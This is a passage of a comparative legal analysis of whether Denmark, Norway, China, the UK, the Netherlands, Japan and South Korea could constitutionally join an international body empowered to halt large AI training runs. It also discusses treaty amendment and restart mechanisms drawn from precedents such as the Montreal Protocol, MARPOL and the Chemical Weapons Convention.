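Denmark could probably join the book's halt body with 90 votes, even though other states could outvote it, if the body's decisions bound only states and a Danish statute and regulator applied them to companies. If the council's limits applied to companies directly, Denmark would need 150 votes or a referendum. The power to change a FLOP threshold would satisfy the specification test fairly easily, because the treaty names both the quantity and the procedure.

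The amendment clause in the MIRI draft would be much more vulnerable. The Executive Council could use it to give the technical body new powers, which is close to letting the organisation define its own authority. The inspectors raise the same problem as in Germany, because section 20 allows delegation only to international authorities. If a Danish court did not regard a Chinese inspector as part of such an authority, direct approval powers would need a constitutional amendment. Parliament would have to pass the amendment, then pass it again after an election, and at least 40 percent of the whole electorate would have to vote for it in a referendum.

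### Norway: three quarters, with an exception

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which applies most of the EU's market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Norway's parliament, the Storting, therefore often has to approve powers for bodies that Norwegians did not elect.

Article 115 of Norway's constitution lets the Storting give an international organisation powers that normally belong to Norwegian authorities, within specified fields. At least two thirds of the members must be present, and three quarters of those present must agree. If all 169 members are present, 43 can block the transfer, but if only the minimum of 113 attend, 85 votes are enough to pass it.

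A committee report, Stortinget's *Innst. 464 S (2025–2026)*, contains a proposal to tighten the rules whose sponsors point out that the Storting has used Article 115 only twice since adopting it in 1962. It did so to join the EEA in 1992, by 130 votes to 35, and to join the EU's system of financial supervision in 2016. The sponsors add that the article was inspired by Denmark's section 20, which Denmark has used far more often. (They call the Danish referendums advisory, but section 20 itself lets the voters reject a bill.)

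For all other transfers, the Storting has used Article 26, which governs treaties in general and requires only a simple majority. Article 26 does not mention transfers of power, but government lawyers and the Storting developed an exception over time that allows a simple majority when a transfer is "of limited significance" (*lite inngripende*, roughly "not very intrusive"). The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023) counts 22 uses of this exception in the EEA alone.

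#### The ACER case

The ruling concerned the EU's third package of energy market laws, which created ACER, an agency that can settle disputes between national regulators about cross-border power cables. For Norway, the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA), which polices the EEA agreement, formally makes the decision, but it acts on ACER's draft and seldom has reason to depart from it. ESA addresses its decision to the Norwegian energy regulator, which must carry it out and cannot take instructions from the government. ESA can also demand information directly from energy companies and impose fines of up to 1 percent of annual turnover on those that refuse.

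In March 2018 the Storting rejected a proposal to use Article 115 by 72 votes to 24 and then approved the package by simple majority. No to the EU, a campaign group, sued. It argued that electricity is vital to the country, that the package would raise prices, and that the transfer was therefore far from limited.

All seventeen justices who heard the case ruled for the state. They distinguished decisions that bind Norway as a state from decisions that bind people and companies in Norway without a further Norwegian decision. Only the second kind normally counts as a transfer of powers, so the European energy market and most of the package fell outside the test, regardless of how much they affected electricity prices.

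The judges counted ESA's power over the regulator as a borderline transfer, "at the extreme" of the concept, because ESA's decisions did not bind any company but the government could no longer instruct its own regulator. The transfer was also limited. ESA could act only if national regulators failed to agree within six months or jointly asked it to. It dealt with technical questions and could not set prices or order new cables. Companies could still challenge the Norwegian regulator's decisions in Norwegian courts. The power to fine companies was a more typical transfer, but it was very narrow, and ESA had never used it.

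The Supreme Court of Norway also confirmed the factors that decide such cases, which include the kind and scope of the power, Norway's influence in the body, the importance of the interests affected, and whether Norwegian authorities can correct harmful results. A power to make general rules usually leaves a body more discretion than a power to decide individual cases. If a transfer exceeds the limit and goes to an organisation that Norway does not belong to, the Storting cannot use Article 115 and has to amend the constitution.

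Two further holdings make it easier for the Storting to use a simple majority. It does not have to add up earlier transfers in the same field, so several small transfers can each pass by a simple majority. If it has properly considered the question, the courts will overrule it only when the procedure was unconstitutional beyond reasonable doubt.

#### Is the exception too wide?

Eirik Holmøyvik and Christoffer Conrad Eriksen, two law professors, object that the constitution was meant to be simple and that any transfer, large or small, should need the special majority. They consider the court's reasoning circular, because the court treats the Storting's practice as constitutional on the ground that it is the Storting's practice. Their criticism is persuasive on the text, since neither article contains the exception. It also fits the purpose of Article 115, which is to protect a minority, because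 that protection is weak if the majority can decide when the minority has a veto.

The Storting has now rejected a proposal to close the gap by requiring a three-quarters majority for every transfer. In June 2026 most of the committee, including members from the Labour, Progress and Conservative parties, recommended against it. Vermes (2026), in *De banker gjennom EUs lover*, reports that the full Storting voted it down in the first week of November. In *Hver gang Frp har sjansen trekker partiet seg*, Nyholt (2026), who represents the left-wing Red Party, accuses the pro-EU parties of misusing the constitution and attacks the Progress Party for helping them.

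The exception may still be growing. Earlier in June the Storting debated a new power for ESA to fine companies in state aid cases. A proposal to ask the Supreme Court whether a simple majority was enough got 48 of the 101 votes cast. According to *Prosedyreforordningen på 1-2-3* (Harper, 2026), a fact sheet from No to the EU, the justice ministry's lawyers concluded in 2014 that this power needed a three-quarters majority, but have since changed their minds.

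AI regulation has already raised the same issue. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces a Norwegian ministry's December 2024 assessment of the EU's AI Act. The Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the developers of general-purpose models. The ministry treated supervision by EU bodies as a transfer of authority and concluded that Norway would need special wording in the EEA decision. The usual solution would be to give ESA the final decision, as in the energy package.

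#### A halt body under Article 115

If a halt body's decisions bound only states, the Storting could probably approve either draft with 85 votes, even if the body decided by majority vote. The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would be an ordinary treaty obligation, like the rules of the energy market, and its economic effects would not change the number of votes needed. But the Supreme Court warned in a 2021 opinion on EU railway rules that the power to bind Norway in this way is "hardly unlimited", and a treaty that gave a foreign council control of a whole industry could test that limit.

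If the decisions applied directly to companies, the Storting would need 127 votes to approve the treaty. The power to change the training limit goes far beyond settling technical disputes about power cables, because it is a power to make general rules with wide discretion and large effects on the economy. Norway might not have a seat on the book's council and would have none on MIRI's, and it could correct a harmful decision only by leaving the treaty.

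The energy package suggests a middle way, in which the halt body would address a pause order to a Norwegian regulator that has to carry it out. One order about one run might count as limited, especially if the developer could still challenge it in a Norwegian court. A general change to the threshold probably would not, because the regulator would have no real choice and the rule would affect every developer. This arrangement may also be too slow to stop a large run. ESA made its first decision under the energy package in April 2023, and the Norwegian regulator did not issue its own decision to the grid company until August.

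### How long the harder route takes

The fastest amendments took a few months or less. France amended its constitution eleven weeks after the first Maastricht decision and less than six months after the decision on the International Criminal Court. The Amsterdam amendment took almost thirteen months, and the death penalty amendment took sixteen. Ireland held its referendum on the Single European Act less than seven weeks after the *Crotty* judgment, and about 70 percent of those voting approved.

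Defeat in a referendum delays ratification by about a year. Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008, and each time approved the treaty sixteen months later. Danish voters accepted Maastricht in May 1993, eleven months after rejecting it. Governments can also avoid the risk of defeat by not holding the vote. Ireland signed the agreement on the Unified Patent Court in 2013, planned a referendum on it for June 2024 and then postponed the vote. Denmark's government fell short of the five-sixths majority in parliament for the same agreement, but put it to the voters in May 2014 and won.

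Lawsuits take longer but do not always delay a treaty. The Danish case over Maastricht lasted about five years and the Norwegian energy case almost as long, but both treaties applied in the meantime. If the plaintiffs had won either case, the government would have had to fix an approval that other states had relied on for years. France avoids most of this risk by reviewing treaties before ratifying them.

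Norway's slowest route is to amend its constitution. It might need to do this if a court decided that the power really went to the United States and China rather than to an organisation Norway belongs to. One Storting must receive the proposal, and the next must pass it by a two-thirds majority, which is 113 votes if every member is present. Norway cannot hold early elections and the next one is due in September 2029, so an amendment proposed in 2027 could not pass before that autumn.

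A second vote usually requires concessions. Denmark obtained exemptions from the single currency, common defence and parts of justice policy before its voters accepted Maastricht, and Ireland obtained guarantees on taxation and neutrality before its second vote on Lisbon. The other states could accept these concessions because the rest of each treaty still worked. Negotiators of a halt treaty could offer a reluctant country a council seat, a longer notice period for new limits or a right to leave sooner. They could not offer an exemption from the training limit, because developers could then move their largest runs to that country.

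## China, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

None of these five states must hold a referendum before joining a halt body, and only the Netherlands ever requires a special majority in parliament. Their consent matters because companies based there develop advanced AI or supply the chips and equipment it needs. Chinese developers are the closest competitors of the leading American ones, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

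| State | Who approves the treaty | Rank of a treaty at home | Can a court test it against the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Standing Committee of the legislature | Below the constitution; rank against statutes unsettled | No |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, unless the House of Commons objects | No force without a statute | No |
| Netherlands | Both houses, by two thirds if the treaty departs from the constitution | Above statutes, where a provision can bind everyone | No |
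| Japan | Both houses, but the lower house prevails | Above statutes, below the constitution | Only in a very clear case |
| South Korea | National Assembly, by simple majority | Equal to statutes | Yes |

### China: who decides

Under Article 67 of the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements. The Standing Committee is the permanent organ of the Congress, the national legislature, which meets once a year. China's treaty procedure law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), requires this step for treaties that include political treaties, those that differ from existing Chinese law, and those whose parties have agreed that ratification is necessary. A halt treaty would almost certainly need it. The State Council, China's cabinet,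 examines the signed text and sends it to the Standing Committee, and the president then ratifies it in line with the committee's decision.

The Communist Party makes the real decision earlier. Since January 2023, officials have had to report any treaty that involves vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023), the main statute on foreign policy, puts a "central leading body" in charge of strategy and major policies. In Chinese political usage, "central" refers to a Party organisation rather than a government one, as SOAS China Institute's *China's new Foreign Relations Law* (2023) explains.

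China can approve an international agreement quickly when its leadership wants to. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and will host it in Shanghai. The Standing Committee ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), less than four months after the signing on 16 July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). But WAICO is a poor test of China's willingness to delegate authority, because its announced work is cooperation, practical partnerships and help for poorer countries, none of which would let it stop a Chinese training run.

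The 1990 law requires China to amend or leave a treaty by the same procedure it used to join. Under the MIRI draft, China's representative on a halt body could therefore agree to an amendment only after the Standing Committee had approved it. The US Senate could attach a similar condition to its own consent. The law does not mention decisions that an international body makes under a treaty, so a new training limit would probably need no vote in Beijing unless officials treated it as an amendment.

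### A constitutional limit without a court

Article 30 of China's Foreign Relations Law forbids treaties that contravene the constitution. Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, notes that the law was the first Chinese statute to expressly rank treaties below the constitution, and argues that it gives constitutional review a new legal basis.

The Standing Committee conducts the review, because the constitution gives it the power to interpret the constitution and oversee its enforcement. The same committee ratifies treaties, so it would be judging its own decision. The full Congress can revoke an inappropriate decision of the Standing Committee, but a developer in Shenzhen cannot challenge a treaty's constitutionality in court. Article 30 is therefore useful mainly to the government, as a reason to refuse a clause during negotiations.

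Article 31 matters more for a body that makes decisions later. It requires China to carry out its treaties, but provides that doing so "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". A Chinese ministry could cite this clause to refuse a pause order or an inspection, though the refusal would still breach the treaty. In 1998, Congress gave the US president a similar power to refuse chemical weapons inspections, so the United States has little standing to object to the clause.

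China also has a fast way to apply outside decisions at home. Under Article 35, the foreign ministry issues a notice of binding Security Council sanctions, government departments and provinces act on it, and every organisation and individual in Chinese territory must comply, without a new statute for each resolution. The article covers only the Security Council, where China has a veto, so a halt body would need a similar clause. The legislature's plan up to 2028, translated by NPC Observer (2023), lists 130 projects but does not include a general AI law or a revision of the treaty procedure law. However, the plan is not binding and leaves room for unlisted bills on AI.

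### Why China might still refuse

China's consent depends on whether the Party leadership wants the treaty, because China's rules, unlike constitutional limits elsewhere, give opposition parties, voters, courts or companies almost no way to block one. In public statements, the leadership has favoured something much weaker than the MIRI draft.

In August 2026 Sun, the coordinator for AI affairs at China's foreign ministry, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" with the United Nations as the main channel, and warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources (*Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, 2026). A year earlier, a vice foreign minister had asked for sovereign equality, equal decision-making and protection of every country's right to develop AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends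 the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). The ministry's *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) also describes cybersecurity as a major issue for every country's sovereignty.

Neither draft treaty fits these positions well. The MIRI draft would give China a veto, which protects its sovereignty, but a council of two states is hard to reconcile with equal decision-making. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more equal, but its council could outvote China, so decisions would not require consensus. China also says it wants to protect the right to develop AI, which both drafts would restrict. Governments do abandon public positions when a bargain is good enough, so these statements are evidence of China's opening position, not of the terms it would finally accept.

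The 2026 talks with the United States did not go much further. In September President Xi Jinping told President Trump that the two sides could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no treaty, limit or organisation. Trump was even less willing, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

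China's record of complying with binding international decisions is mixed. In 2001 it joined the World Trade Organization, which gave it the access to foreign markets it wanted, and accepted dispute rulings that it could not veto. It has usually changed the measures it lost over, though trading partners have complained that some changes were superficial. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal under the Law of the Sea Convention ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case, and it declared the award null and void.

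A halt would combine features of both cases, because it would benefit China by stopping American training while harming what China regards as its national security. Chinese officials could probably stop a training run within hours if the leadership wanted to comply with a pause order, but no Chinese court could make them act if it did not. Other governments would therefore have good reason to care more about inspections in China than about the wording of its implementing law.

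### The United Kingdom: Parliament can give and take back

British ministers can ratify treaties, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires them to put the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days first. The House of Commons can block ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, while the House of Lords can only make ministers explain why they want to go ahead. Ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases.

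The Act does not cover decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace the treaty, so a pause order would never come before Parliament. A new training limit probably would not either, although one could argue that changing a number in the treaty's text amends it. Even a full amendment might not be covered, because the Act works by delaying the government's consent, and Britain would not be asked to consent under the MIRI draft's amendment clause.

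None of this changes the law for a developer in London. That would take a statute, and the European Communities Act 1972 shows how much force a statute can give to international obligations. Its section 2 covered obligations that arose "from time to time" under the European treaties. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ordered a minister not to enforce part of the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 against Spanish owners of fishing boats because that part appeared to conflict with European law.

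Parliament took the power back by repealing the 1972 Act. The repeal took effect when Britain left the European Union on 31 January 2020, although transitional rules kept most EU law in force until the end of the year. Parliament could pass a similar section for a halt body, and British courts could not strike it down. This is the simplest legal position of the states compared here, but other governments might find it less reassuring because the next Parliament could repeal the section by a majority of one.

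UK ministers cannot change domestic law without Parliament. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Miller*, by eight votes to three, that they needed a statute before giving notice to leave the European Union. Parliament passed the Act within eight weeks. If Parliament gave a halt body's decisions direct force, a prime minister who wanted to resume training would probably need a statute before giving the twelve months' notice to withdraw. Parliament could avoid this by letting ministers withdraw on their own under the original Act.

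A weaker statute could let ministers apply each decision by order. The United Nations Act 1946 does this for Security Council sanctions, letting them make whatever provision seems "necessary or expedient". Ministers used it to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists, including people named by a Security Council committee. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the Supreme Court held that such general words did not authorise ministers to override basic rights, and objected that people on the committee's list had no effective way to challenge their listing in court. Two weeks later, Parliament passed an emergency Act restoring the freezes imposed under one of the orders.

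Parliament can still enforce a halt after *Ahmed*, but the statute must use clear words. If it merely let ministers do what was expedient to carry out the treaty, a developer could challenge an order that stopped its training run without a hearing. The challenge would be weaker than the one in *Ahmed*, because the order would restrict a business activity rather than someone's access to money for food and rent.

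### The Netherlands: open to outside decisions

Of the five constitutions, the Dutch one is the most open to an international body. Article 92 lets a treaty confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on international institutions. That covers nearly every power in the MIRI draft, except perhaps the approvals by American and Chinese inspectors. For those to be covered, the inspectors would have to count as part of the institution, as in Germany and Denmark.

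Both houses of the Dutch parliament must approve a treaty before it binds the Netherlands. Approval can be tacit if, within 30 days, neither house nor a fifth of either house's members asks for a vote. A treaty on halting AI training would certainly be put to a vote. A simple majority is normally enough, even for a treaty that sets up powerful committees. CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement, set up such committees and passed the lower house by 72 votes to 69 in 2020 and the upper house by 40 to 35 in 2022.

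Article 91(3) of the Dutch constitution requires two thirds of the votes cast in each house to approve a treaty that conflicts with the constitution or leads to a conflict with it. If every member votes, that means 100 of 150 in the lower house and 50 of 75 in the upper. Conferring powers on an international body does not in itself trigger this requirement, because Article 92 permits it. A conflict with Article 17 is more likely to do so. Since 2022, that article has expressly guaranteed a fair trial before an independent court when someone's rights and obligations are decided. If an international body could halt a Dutch company's training run and the company had nowhere to appeal, the government would be wise to seek a two-thirds majority.

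The Dutch parliament decides whether a treaty needs the larger majority. The Council of State advises on the bill, but Article 120 of the constitution forbids courts to review whether statutes and treaties are constitutional, so a developer could not bring a challenge like the German lawsuit that overturned Germany's first approval of the Unified Patent Court. The developer could still invoke another treaty, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, against a Dutch statute that carried out the halt.

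The MIRI draft addresses governments, so Dutch courts would probably not apply the body's decisions directly. If the draft instead prohibited any person from training above the limit in force, a Dutch court could apply each new limit without another vote in the Dutch parliament. Criminal penalties would still need a Dutch statute, because Article 16 of the constitution allows punishment only under a legal provision that predates the act.

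The Netherlands might need the European Union's authorisation to join a halt treaty with detailed rules on exports such as ASML's chip-making machines, because trade policy belongs exclusively to the EU. An EU regulation governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, although member states can add their own controls for public security, as the Netherlands did for advanced chip-making machines in 2023. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for such authorisation. Part of it fell within the EU's exclusive powers, so in 2014 the EU's governments adopted a decision authorising the member states to ratify it.

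### Japan: approval by the lower house, and cautious courts

Under Article 73 of Japan's constitution, the Cabinet concludes treaties but needs approval from the Diet, the parliament, beforehand or sometimes afterwards. The lower house's decision stands if the upper house rejects a treaty and the two cannot agree, or if the upper house does not act within 30 days. The lower house approved the revised security treaty with the United States on 20 May 1960 amid mass protests, and the treaty passed automatically on 19 June because the upper house had not voted.

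Since a 1974 statement by Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira, Japanese governments have submitted agreements to the Diet if they require legislation, create new spending obligations or are politically important enough to need ratification. The Cabinet can conclude other agreements on its own, including those that stay within a treaty the Diet has already approved. A halt treaty would need the Diet's approval, but later changes to the limit it sets might not.

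Article 98 of Japan's constitution requires the country to observe its treaties faithfully, and most Japanese lawyers rank treaties above statutes and below the constitution. Article 81 gives the Supreme Court power to review laws, orders, regulations and official acts, but does not mention treaties. The court addressed that omission in the 1959 *Sunagawa* case. Protesters had entered an American air base near Tokyo, and a trial court acquitted them because it found that the presence of US forces violated Article 9, in which Japan renounces war. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that a treaty so highly political was outside judicial review unless it was clearly unconstitutional on its face.

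Courts would very probably treat a treaty to prevent superintelligence the same way. *Sunagawa* would be less help to an official who ordered a company in Osaka to stop training, because courts can review ordinary official acts like that order for their effect on property or academic freedom.

The amendment clause is the weakest point in the MIRI draft. Unlike the Dutch constitution, Japan's has no article on conferring powers on international bodies, and Article 41 makes the Diet the country's sole law-making organ. If the United States and China amended the treaty, the Japanese Cabinet would have concluded no new agreement to submit to the Diet for approval. The government would have to argue that the Diet had accepted all future amendments in advance. Opposition parties would challenge that argument, though courts might well decline to rule on it.

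Japan could already enforce the export restrictions in a halt under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which lets the government require permission for some exports and payments in order to carry out international agreements. In July 2023 the trade ministry used the Act to add 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to the export controls. The Act does not cover training inside Japan, so the Diet would have to pass a new law to halt it.

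### South Korea: a court that can review the treaty

South Korea's constitution deals with the issue more directly. Article 60 requires the National Assembly's consent to treaties on important international organisations, treaties that restrict sovereignty and treaties on matters that need legislation. A halt treaty would fall into all three categories, but the threshold for consent is low. A majority of the 300 members must attend and a majority of those present must agree, so 76 votes can be enough.

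Under Article 6 of South Korea's constitution, a properly concluded treaty has the same effect as domestic law. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce in school meals because it broke world trade rules. But in 2009 the court held that a Chinese tile maker could not rely on those rules to challenge anti-dumping duties, because the rules governed relations between states. A Korean developer would have the same difficulty relying on a treaty in court if the halt body approved a restart but the Korean government refused permission.

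In South Korea, treaties rank with statutes, so the Constitutional Court reviews them the same way, and six of its nine justices must agree to strike one down. In 1999 it upheld a challenged provision of the agreement on US forces in Korea. In 2013 it dismissed a complaint that the free trade agreement with the United States had in effect amended the constitution without a referendum. The court reasoned that a treaty with the rank of a statute cannot amend the constitution, so nobody had lost a right to vote in a referendum. That reasoning helps a government that wants to join a body that could halt AI training without holding a referendum. But a treaty with the rank of a statute also remains open to challenge after Korea has joined, whenever a court has to apply it in a case.

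The best ground for such a challenge may be Article 75, which allows the president to issue decrees on matters that a statute delegates "with the scope specifically defined". The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, already relies on such a decree to set the amount of training computation above which a model's developer has safety duties. The Assembly could likewise set a range for the halt limit in the statute and leave each change to a decree. If the statute instead adopted whatever limit the technical body chose, a company could argue that the Assembly had given a foreign body more discretion than it may give its own president.

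### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, nearly all at TSMC, but it has had no seat in the United Nations since 1971 and cannot join most treaties. China would almost certainly veto any wording that treated it as a state. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Three existing arrangements offer possible ways around this. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and it sits alongside China as a "fishing entity" in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards to Taiwan's nuclear material under agreements that involve the United States, although Taiwan is not a member. Taiwan can also bind its own companies. In 2009 its legislature approved the two main UN human rights covenants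 and passed a statute giving them domestic force. The UN refused to accept the ratification, but the statute took effect anyway. A similar statute could require TSMC to report its chip sales and could apply the treaty's training limits in Taiwan. The legislature would then be following the decisions of a body on which China had a vote and Taiwan did not, and it would find that very hard to defend to voters unless Taiwan at least had a right to be heard.

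## Drafting halt and restart clauses that can pass review

Constitutional courts object more readily when an international body creates a duty than when it removes one. The drafters of a halt treaty can therefore make it harder to lower the training limit than to raise it. Existing treaties contain usable examples of most of the clauses a halt treaty would need, although the examples that satisfy the most constitutions tend to be slow or uncertain.

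### A veto for each state

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, can adopt binding decisions only by mutual agreement. A decision does not bind members that abstain from it. Under Article 6 of the OECD's founding convention, a decision binds a member only after that member has complied with its own constitutional procedures.

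A halt treaty could apply the same rule to any lowering of the limit. This would meet most of the objections in the states compared so far, because each parliament could insist on voting first. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that a single government blocks the change. If each of 38 governments had an independent 2 percent chance of objecting to a change, all of them would agree only 46 percent of the time. With 100 governments, the figure falls to 13 percent. The OECD's rule on abstention would not suit a halt, because abstaining would exempt a government from the training limit.

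None of these constitutions seems to require a veto over raising the limit, so drafters could require unanimity to tighten a halt and two thirds of the votes to lift it. Governments that join mainly because they fear what others might train would probably object, but on political rather than constitutional grounds.

### Silence as consent

Under an opt-out procedure, a change takes effect unless governments object within a set time. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, uses this procedure widely. Its older treaties required a large share of the parties to accept each amendment, which the IMO says "led to long delays". Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a third of the parties, or states with half of the world's merchant fleet, can block an amendment (gCaptain, 2025). They have at least ten months to object. The shortest time between an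 amendment's adoption and its entry into force is 16 months, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipowners' association.

A government can also avoid being bound by a change without blocking it for other states. Under the SOLAS convention on safety at sea, most changes to the annex do not bind a state that objected to them (text reproduced by i-law). A party to MARPOL can declare that a change to an annex will not bind it until it expressly approves. The US statute that implements MARPOL specifies who must respond to each proposal. The Secretary of State can act on changes to most of the annexes, while changes to the main text go to the Senate. A halt statute should copy this division, because otherwise the United States could take on a new duty because no official replied in time.

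The International Health Regulations show an opt-out in use. The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to them in June 2024, and each member had ten months from the formal notice to reject them. The United States did so on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Although it had already announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization, the amendments would have bound it if it had stayed silent. Two cabinet secretaries made the decision without a vote in Congress. The opt-out protected American sovereignty, but it let one administration reject rules that another had helped to negotiate.

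Governments accept silence as consent more easily for routine changes than for large ones. In October 2025 the IMO's environment committee was due to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their emissions. The United States asked the committee to require explicit acceptance instead of counting silence as consent, which Lloyd's List called a last-minute attempt to make the rules harder to adopt. The framework would then have taken effect only after two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's fleet, accepted it. The committee never voted on the request. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*.

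In a later submission, quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework after formal submission*, the United States argued that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". On 4 December 2026, IMO members again put off a decision, although most backed the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that critics now expect nothing to take effect before 2030. A lower limit on AI training would affect at least as much money, so a halt treaty should set the acceptance procedure in its own text rather than leave the choice to a later meeting.

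The framework's text also set fixed dates on the assumption of tacit acceptance. BIMCO points out that some of the framework's requirements could have become retroactive under the slower procedure. A halt treaty should instead set deadlines as a number of days after notification.

Letting states that object exempt themselves would defeat a compute limit for the same reason that letting them abstain would. The drafters could instead provide that any objection within 60 days suspends the change for every state. Each state would then have a veto, but would have to object publicly to use it.

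### Adjustment by qualified majority

Article 2(9) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets the parties vote to change how fast they phase out a chemical the treaty already controls, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The decision normally takes effect six months after the official notice, so the whole process takes at least a year.

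If all 189 states that belonged to the Protocol in 2006 had voted, an adjustment would have needed 126 votes. The original rule also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In an amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the parties later replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. A halt treaty could use either version. A rule based on shares of computing capacity would probably give the United States a veto, because it has more than half of the world's AI computing power. Requiring separate majorities of states with and without large data centres would protect both groups, but not any single country.

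Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority can adjust the controls on listed chemicals for all parties, but it must base adjustments on scientific assessments and cannot add a new chemical. Adding one takes an amendment that states ratify separately. A halt treaty could similarly let a qualified majority move the training limit between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP and require ratification for anything outside that range. The Bundestag would then know how far the limit could move before it voted on the treaty, and an Irish government could argue that voters were giving up a defined amount of control. France would probably still have to amend its constitution, because other governments could outvote it on an important subject.

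Congress has limited how far American law follows these adjustments. When the parties set the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide in September 1997, American law was due to end production in 2001. Congress relaxed the American deadline on 21 October 1998. The U.S. Code requires the EPA to follow a schedule "not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties later brought their deadline forward, that clause would not let the EPA follow them.

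For most other ozone-depleting chemicals, Congress instead required the EPA to tighten its rules if the parties modify the Protocol to phase out a substance faster. Anyone can petition for such a rule. The agency has 180 days to answer and, if it agrees, one year to issue final regulations. A frozen date is constitutionally very safe, because Congress has read everything it enacts. But it would put the United States in breach as soon as a halt body lowered the limit, and it would keep the American ban in place after the body had raised the limit.

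### A simpler route for technical changes

Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft could borrow from Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which separates amendments from administrative and technical changes. An amendment passes only if no party votes against it, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. A technical change to an annex is easier to make. The Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within another 90 days. An objection sends the matter to a conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. Once approved, the change takes effect for all parties after 180 days.

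These periods add up to about a year, and an objection makes the process longer. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding nerve agents from the Novichok family to the convention's strictest list. The change took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the proposal.

The procedure for technical changes is constitutionally sound only if the treaty clearly defines "technical". A new way of counting FLOP on a new kind of chip would qualify, but a tenfold cut in the training limit would not, even though it changes only one number. The treaty should therefore list the technical items and send any doubtful proposal to the full conference. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the full conference also decides whether a disputed change is technical.

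### Stated criteria and expert certification

The largest gap in the MIRI draft is that it does not say when training may resume. Criteria for lifting a halt would fill that gap. They would also help in the courts of all four states compared at the end of this section, because those courts all ask, in some form, whether the legislature knew what it was approving.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the closest precedent for a restart. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 listed the steps Iran had to take, such as removing centrifuges, and provided that earlier UN sanctions would end when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported to the Council that Iran had taken them. The agency reported this on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions ended that day. Because governments had already chosen the steps, the inspectors only had to check whether Iran had taken them and did not need to judge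 whether Iran was "safe".

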